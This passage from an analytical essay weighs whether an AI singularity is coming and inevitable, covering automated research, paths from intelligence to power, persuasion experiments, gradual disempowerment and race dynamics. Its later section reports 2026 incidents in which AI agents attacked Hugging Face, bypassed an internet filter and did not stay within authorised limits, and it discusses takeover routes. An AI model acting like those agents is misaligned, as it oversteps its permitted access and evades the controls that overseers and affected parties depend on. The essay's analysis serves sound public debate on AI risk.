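Anthropic's training schedule hints at how soon better data might arrive. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August to September, and September to October, or one every month or two. This interval isn't Ord's generation time, since work on the three probably overlapped and Model 2 may have contributed little to Model 3. But a company that finishes models this often could measure within a year whether each one speeds up work on its successors.

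METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, went further and wrote that the company seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Both thresholds concern the speed of research, and a company can cross them without a self-sustaining loop. The loop was still too weak to sustain itself, according to Cunningham and colleagues' September estimate.

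Only the first of the three observations is well established, that AI does a large and growing share of AI R&D, at least at Anthropic. The second, that capability there is rising faster as a result, is probably true, but the size of the effect is uncertain and the evidence is mostly private. Nobody has yet shown the third, that this gain is contributing to the next round of improvement.

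## From greater intelligence to greater power than humans

Suppose the loop does run, and AI companies end up with machines far better than any person at science, programming and mathematics. Being cleverer would not by itself make those machines more powerful than human society. Arguments for the singularity often skip the step from intelligence to power, perhaps because the word "superintelligence" suggests both.

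Power here means social power, the ability to get things done through people and institutions or against their resistance. It differs from skill at intellectual tasks, and people often have one without the other. Chess programs have outplayed the best human players for about two decades without gaining power over anyone. A head of government of average ability can send an army across a border, which the best physicist in the country can't do.

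Luuk expresses the distinction as a formula. He scores an agent's intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C), meaning the range of actions it can take, from 0 to 1. Its effect on the world is then IKC + KC + C. The first term represents new discoveries, the second known procedures and the third authority alone. An agent with perfect intelligence and knowledge but a control of 0.1 scores 0.3. An agent with an intelligence of 0.2, a knowledge of 0.5 and a control of 0.9 scores 1.44, nearly five times higher.

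Luuk offers the formula only as a sketch. It describes a single moment, but a clever agent might use the little control it has to get more, so the dispute is mostly about how intelligence could raise C.

### Butler, Turing and Good

The idea that machines will rule people is older than computers. *Babbage Meets Darwin* tells how Samuel Butler came to write about it while he was a sheep farmer on a remote ranch in New Zealand. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, Butler asked what kind of creature would succeed humans as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were already building it. He predicted that machines would treat people as people treat horses and dogs, and on the whole kindly, because they would still need someone to feed them, repair them and build their offspring.

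In Butler's account, machines gain power over people by being useful, not by thinking. Usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays for animals, so useful machines multiply, and "more men are daily bound down as slaves to tend them". He called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. But being unable to give something up doesn't necessarily make people its servants. People couldn't give up wheat either, and wheat doesn't govern them. Dependence gives power to the thing people depend on, or to its owner, only when one of them can set conditions for its use.

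Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in a talk for a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) pointed out that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, "therefore", he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Living long and talking to one another might explain why machines would become more intelligent, but not how they would come to control anything. *Irony with a Point* notes that Turing was targeting intellectuals who feared for their jobs, so he may have meant the remark partly to provoke.

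Good's proviso that the first ultraintelligent machine must be docile implies that one that was not docile would escape control, but he also did not say how.

### A lead that no rival can resist

Bostrom argues that superintelligence could bring a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. The first superintelligence, or whoever had it, could develop weapons, defences and methods of spying that nobody else could match, and use them before anyone caught up.

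A lead matters more when capability is growing faster. Suppose two companies follow the same growth curve, six months apart. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every three months, the leader is four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. This route therefore depends on a fast takeoff. The leader must also keep its methods secret and turn its research into working equipment before the gap closes.

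A technological lead may still not be enough to dominate rivals. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union kept its hold on eastern Europe and built a bomb of its own. America had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not want another war. Those who believe a lead would be decisive can reply that the bomb was a single device, whereas superintelligence would improve weapons, factories and strategy all at once. That reply is fair if better planning leads to physical equipment quickly enough.

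Luuk doubts that machines more intelligent than humans would suddenly become more powerful too, because intelligence can't speed up experiments. He uses Archimedes to illustrate that a brilliant mind can't make up for missing knowledge. But a modern AI system starts with much of what humanity has written down, so it is much better placed than Archimedes. Luuk allows for this, and thinks a sudden takeover is most plausible where it requires no new physical science, either because something dangerous already exists and little authorisation is needed to use it, or because the decisive moves are purely digital.

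He therefore recommends barriers. In his digital simulation, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible steps also needed a slow authorisation, its advantage fell to 2.8 times, because both agents had to wait equally long for each authorisation. However, agents in the simulation cannot trick or break their way past a barrier, which a superintelligent agent with bad intentions would try first.

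### Numbers and speed

Machines might not need to be individually brilliant if there were enough of them. Copies are quick to make and can work day and night. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that people could closely oversee so much work done so fast.

A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the technology publisher O'Reilly, gives the example of hiring discrimination. When employers rejected qualified women and minority applicants, a person used to have to make each decision. Software can make the same decision about a vast number of applicants without being any cleverer than the person it replaced.

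A large number of AI copies would gain power over society only if they worked toward the same goal. If a million customers rented a million copies, many of the copies would work against one another, as opposing lawyers do. Copies of one model may still cooperate more easily than people do, since they share the same training. They would also need bank accounts, machinery or people willing to act for them, as well as electricity that nobody could cut off.

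### Persuasion

An agent that could talk people into giving it access would not need to break through barriers. The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model arguing for it, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted about 15 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

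| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points, compared with a neutral chat | Extra change when AI did the persuading |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching hardly helped the debaters. Forty-three of them came back for about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, and they still fell 4.1 points short of it. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Normally it produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when it was slowed down, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion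 as accurate ones. So the AI seems to have won because of how much it wrote, rather than through a superhuman understanding of people.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

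Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

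A persuader gains power only if it can reach the people who matter and get them to risk or give up something important. These participants were paid volunteers who risked at most a pound. A bank official or an army officer has more to lose, and usually has to get past colleagues and procedures. But an AI system can try far more often. The canvassers in the third experiment had typically each held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. A company running 10,000 copies of an AI system at once could hold that many in a quarter of an hour, if it could find enough people willing to talk. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

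The power might also go to people rather than machines. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if both sides in a political contest use the best systems, the companies that supply those systems could influence the result by deciding which positions each side can use them to argue for.

### Handing over the work

Kulveit and colleagues describe how machines could gain more power than humans without an intelligence explosion or a plot by the machines. They start from the idea that the economy serves people because it depends on their work and spending. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because someone pays for that person's work too. Governments also need people, for instance as taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think this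 need, along with voting and consumer choice, keeps institutions roughly in line with what people want.

If machines did nearly all work better and more cheaply, the need for people would fade. Firms that insisted on human staff or close human oversight would lose to competitors that didn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would speed up the change. A state that relied on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens, and companies could use their new wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

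People might not notice at first that they were losing power, because they could still be growing richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of all spending and machines the rest, and human spending grows by 2 per cent a year while machine spending grows by 10 per cent. After thirty years people spend 80 per cent more than at the start, but direct less than half of all spending. After fifty years they direct about 17 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, the worse case, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

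This resembles Butler's letter, except that Butler expected the machines to treat us kindly because they would always need us. Kulveit and colleagues think the danger begins when machines no longer need us.

The argument requires machines that can replace people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalled while machines still needed human partners, workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

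Another weak point is that people own the machines. If ordinary people held enough of them, through pensions or the state, they could live on the profits and still decide how to spend the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners would increasingly let AI make those decisions. That may well happen with small shareholders, but a few large owners could keep control and become extremely powerful. Most of humanity would then lose power to other people, which is a serious danger but a different one from rule by machines. Whether people could refuse to hand over so much control is part of the question of inevitability.

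### Access, institutions and slow adoption

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the step from intelligence to power in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They propose "unpacking intelligence into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes their diagram of the disagreement, in which people who expect superintelligence treat a more capable system as more or less bound to be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that whether greater capability leads to greater power depends on institutions, incentives and regulation.

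Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, improving a model doesn't give it a medical licence or a seat on a company's board. They don't expect self-improving AI to change this, though they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

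They also expect adoption to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan separates inventing a method from making products and from diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. The guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 per cent in 2023 to 12 per cent in 2024.

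Those figures are old, but newer ones still don't point to a sudden handover. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) that 22 per cent of American firms were using AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. At that pace it would take about eleven more years to reach 90 per cent. Large firms are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

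These numbers are good evidence against the idea that institutions will yield power as soon as machines are intelligent enough. They are weaker evidence against the other routes. Low average adoption is little evidence against a decisive lead, because one company can use its own systems intensively while most firms hardly use them, as Anthropic already does for writing code. Gradual disempowerment works through adoption, so slow adoption delays it but doesn't prevent it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too quickly from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is like earlier technologies.

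Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control is weaker. They write that people can control AI without first making its goals match their own, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which AI agents acted outside their permitted scope. Those agents did not gain lasting power over anyone, but the cases suggest that enforcing limits on AI is much harder than writing them down.

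### Society as a rival intelligence

A single machine would be competing with human society rather than with one person, and society is itself a kind of collective intelligence, with specialists, libraries and computers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people owe their abilities more to their tools than to their biology, and those tools now include AI. Better AI would therefore often strengthen people as well as machines. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

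The persuasion study is some evidence against the second prediction but doesn't refute it. Changing someone's opinion of a policy is different from getting them to harm themselves, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. The debaters could also study the AI beforehand but not use it during a conversation, so the study did not test a person and an AI working together.

A team of a person and an AI is better than the AI alone only if the person adds something. For some years, strong chess players working with computers could beat a computer playing alone, but the programs improved until the human partner had little left to contribute. People may stay useful for much longer in politics and business, which don't have fixed rules as chess does. They may also keep a role because the law requires a human signature, or because other people prefer to deal with a human.

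The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also doubt that AI will make existing institutions obsolete. In an essay excerpted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they mock writers who think artificial general intelligence will dissolve human institutions and leave "only pure, undiluted progress". According to the Knight Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page, they deny that such AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

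Large organisations offer some support for this optimism. A government department or a big company knows and does far more than any of its members, and people still manage to govern such bodies, though imperfectly. But this is partly because the staff are people too, and can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest regimes in history depended on human beings to keep running. Machine staff might not resist in these ways.

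## Whether it is inevitable

The last of the five steps is that nobody can stop the process. People who call the singularity inevitable often run together three claims:

1. It is possible.
2. It is likely if nobody acts to prevent it.
3. Nobody can prevent it.

Each claim needs evidence of its own. Polio would probably spread again if people stopped vaccinating, but they can prevent that, and do.

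In *The Singularity*, Chalmers makes only the first two claims. His conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", which include a decision to stop. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, also accepts the first two claims and rejects the third in *Why the future doesn’t need us* (2000). He wrote the essay because he found Kurzweil's forecasts convincing and frightening. Vinge and Kurzweil make all three claims. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil takes his exponential trend as proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

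It also matters whether "inevitable" means soon or eventually. If governments could delay superintelligence by fifty years but not prevent it, the third claim would be true in the second sense, but people would have those fifty years to prepare.

### Competition, trends and completion

Vinge argues that competition would keep work toward the singularity going even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he writes that all advances in automation bring such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expects safety rules to fail too, because rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able, and competitors would build unrestricted ones. A ban on thinking machines would also leave open the other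 routes he describes to superhuman intelligence, such as closer links between people and computers.

Vinge's argument explains well why one country's ban would fail. It is weaker against a ban that all the leading countries enforce, because no obvious rival would remain outside it. Vinge assumes that some of them would cheat, but that depends on what they stand to gain and how likely they are to be caught. The other routes may also be much slower, so they better support the claim that the singularity will happen eventually than the claim that it will happen soon.

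Kurzweil bases his case for inevitability on the growth of computing power per dollar, which continued through two world wars and the Great Depression. He treats recessions as minor deviations from an exponential trend. Mises Wire's *Exponential Growth or State-Powered Stagnation* quotes his view that people would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition" to stop the progression.

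But nobody fought those wars to stop computing. In the Second World War, governments paid for some of the first electronic computers, to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. The trend survived disruptions that weren't aimed at it, which is little evidence that it would survive a deliberate attempt to stop it. Governments also restrict competition in particular products without repealing capitalism. For example, a company can't sell a new medicine without approval, however strong the competition.

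Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offers a more careful argument, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasons that progress in other areas makes a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough.

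AI training shows how this could happen. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars now would cost a thousand dollars in under thirteen years. Governments can monitor a few giant data centres today, but they could not monitor everyone who has a thousand dollars. However, efficiency would probably improve more slowly if a ban also covered much of the research behind it.

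Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult ever to reach, or people might never develop it even though other research continued. A lasting ban would be an example of the second, so the conjecture can't be used to prove that bans will fail. It already assumes they will. He also notes that people may obtain a capability and not use it. They could know how to build an AI system that designs its own successors and still not let one do so unsupervised.

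### The race as a game

Vinge's argument has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. The game is symmetrical, so the rival faces the same payoffs.

| First company | Rival | First company's payoff | Payoff if racing risks a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
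| Slows | Slows | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 2.5 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | −1.5 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −1 |

Without the risk of disaster, the first company does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

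Verification can change this. Suppose the companies agree to slow down, and each has a probability p of catching the other cheating in time to race as well. A company that cheats gets 4 if it isn't caught in time and 1 if it is, an average of 4 − 3p. Keeping the agreement gives 3, so cheating is the worse choice once p is above one third. Inspectors can therefore miss nearly two thirds of cheating and still deter it. But if an undetected winner gets 10 instead of 4, p has to be above about 78 per cent. Inspections therefore need to be better the more firmly companies believe that the first superintelligence will dominate the world.

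A shared fear of disaster changes the game in a different way. In the last column, each company loses 10 points in a disaster, which has a probability of 15 per cent if one company races and 20 per cent if both do. A company now does better by slowing down if its rival slows down, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, because slowing down alone would only cut the probability of disaster from 20 to 15 per cent. Each company therefore does what it expects the other to do, so they can end up either both slowing down or both racing.

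So Vinge is wrong that deadly fear would make no difference, though it would not guarantee restraint. If the second racer raised the probability of disaster above 25 per cent, a company would do better to slow down even while its rival raced. But a company that dismisses the danger will act on the payoffs in the third column and race.

Agreement is harder when more companies are involved. If each of ten companies has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, and these chances are independent, the chance that all ten will do so is only about 35 per cent. Few companies can currently afford the largest training runs, so an agreement would be easier to reach now than after a long fall in costs.

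### Who makes the trend continue?

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, objects to the idea of technology as a force with its own direction. He later said, "I do not think the technology is creating itself." He expects large and sudden changes, but writes in the manifesto that whatever happens will be "the responsibility of individual people who do specific things". He gives the example of Americans who borrow money they don't need because it improves the credit ratings that simple programs calculate. The programs seem powerful because lenders chose to rely on them and borrowers adapted.

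Vinge could agree that people make the decisions, since that doesn't show that any one of them can change the result alone. In a traffic jam, for example, each driver chose to drive, but no single driver can clear the jam by going home.

Lanier's argument is stronger when he calls the belief in autonomous technology "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". In the game with a shared danger, a company that expects its rival to race should race too. If enough people in the industry say that nobody can stop, they can cause a race that none of them wanted. But his technical objection is weaker now than when he made it. He saw no sign that people could write software capable of designing its own successors, and AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them.

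Moore's law may depend partly on human decisions. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". From the 1990s, chip companies published shared roadmaps showing what equipment they would need from suppliers and when. On this view, the doubling is regular partly because the industry set a timetable and spent money to meet it.

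Kurzweil answers that the trend is older than the chip, so no industry target can explain all of it. That is a fair reply, and the stall in clock speeds showed that a target can't overcome physical limits. But even if the trend looks natural, people had to pay for it, and chip companies could have spent less on research. Any company that did so alone would have fallen behind rivals that kept to the timetable.

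Chalmers considers how people or machines could decide to stop the process. People might not want to build more intelligent machines, or might prevent others from doing so. The machines might also refuse, perhaps because a more intelligent successor could have different goals. He thinks lack of motivation is a more likely obstacle than lack of ability. He accepts that one willing builder may be enough if it gets there first, but otherwise systems that are already more capable might be able to stop it.

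In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009), the writer Martin Ford argues that automation could slow progress toward a singularity without anyone choosing to slow it. In his account, machines far short of superintelligence could do most routine jobs. Mass unemployment would then reduce consumer spending, and companies would lose their reason to invest in better machines.

Ford identifies a real danger, but lost wages don't simply disappear from the economy. If a company replaces a worker who earns $50,000 with a system that costs $10,000, the other $40,000 becomes profit or lower prices. Total spending falls if the owners save the money and nobody else borrows and spends it. Governments could tax the profits and pay people an income. They might also fund AI for military reasons, even if consumers spent less. A deep slump could delay the singularity, but only if it lasted a long time and affected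 every rich customer for AI, including armies.

### Relinquishment and biological weapons

Joy was most worried about robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines, because one could become many. He thought individuals or small groups could eventually use them for mass destruction with knowledge alone, without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He considered defensive shields either unachievable or as dangerous as the threat. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", which means limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

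The atomic bomb shows how hard it can be to stop developing a technology. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project largely because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, yet the work continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributes this mainly to momentum, since the first test was only weeks away. He quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said the bomb was dropped because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no".

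Joy's example of success is President Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Joy says the United States stopped because such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy afterwards, so its research would have helped terrorists and hostile states. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In terms of the game, it had concluded that racing would leave it worse off whatever the Soviet Union did, so it could stop without trusting its rival.

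The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

This case counts against Vinge's argument, because a great power gave up a weapon that its main rival, the Soviet Union, was able to build. It also shows that a treaty without inspections does little to stop a country from building a banned weapon. But the Soviet programme brought no obvious strategic advantage, so the country that stopped did not suffer for it.

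AI is a harder case because it is useful and profitable. Few companies lost money when governments gave up biological weapons. Joy admits that the technologies he worries about don't divide neatly into military and commercial uses, and that checking on them would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy and put trade secrets at risk. Large AI data centres are easier to find than a secret germ laboratory, but it is hard to tell from outside what a company is training in them.

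A closer precedent for a temporary pause comes from genetics. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules, and the experiments resumed. The halt gave them time to write those rules, and the field then grew very quickly.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied to Joy that giving up whole fields would be "economic suicide" and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He called nanotechnology the inevitable result of a general trend towards smaller devices, which many separate projects were pursuing for different reasons. But he accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers could agree never to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment,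 or could make each machine get its copying instructions from a secure central server.

That concession weakens his case for inevitability. If people can keep one dangerous kind of machine from being built, they have some choice about which technologies exist. His warning about underground work is most convincing for technologies that a small laboratory can develop, and much less convincing for training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It will become more convincing for those too if costs fall. A fine-grained rule for AI might require human approval before an AI system trains its successor, but companies would also gain the most by breaking a rule like that.

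### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies did slow some of their own work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it announced a wider pause after an agent got round an internet filter, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

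In the simple version of the game, no company slows down while its rivals race. OpenAI did slow down, probably because it faced some of the danger itself. A company whose agents break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers.

Some people at AI companies also called for everyone to slow down together. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment, as Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). Employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Evaluators with enough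 access could provide the verification that the game requires, and Altman's promise is what a company might do if it wanted to slow down but not alone.

The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. In February Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, which follows the same reasoning as Vinge's argument, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay appeared. A two-week pause is only about 4 per cent of a year, while METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

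The American government has not supplied the missing enforcement. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). The accord that he and six technology companies signed that month covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also refused to support a slowdown. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. That might help them build trust, but it does not limit what either country develops.

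These events refute the claim that companies can't slow down at all while rivals continue. They don't show that anyone can stop the whole industry for long, because each company acted alone and mostly after its own systems had failed. As far as is publicly known, no group of leading companies has tried a joint limit with inspections, so the strongest form of the third claim remains untested.

Companies that describe the process as imminent or unstoppable profit when people believe them. Anthropic described "dramatically accelerated AI progress" as "imminent" in its share prospectus, which investors may take as a reason to buy. Nvidia profits from the competition because it sells chips to most of the competitors. Politicians who think nobody can stop AI also have less reason to regulate it. Calls to slow down can be self-interested too, since a company in the lead might want its rivals to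 keep to an agreed pace.

These claims can be true even if the people making them profit from them. But the claim that AI progress is accelerating has better support than the claim that nobody can stop it. METR has found independent evidence of acceleration, while the evidence for the second claim comes largely from the behaviour of companies and governments that have chosen not to stop it.
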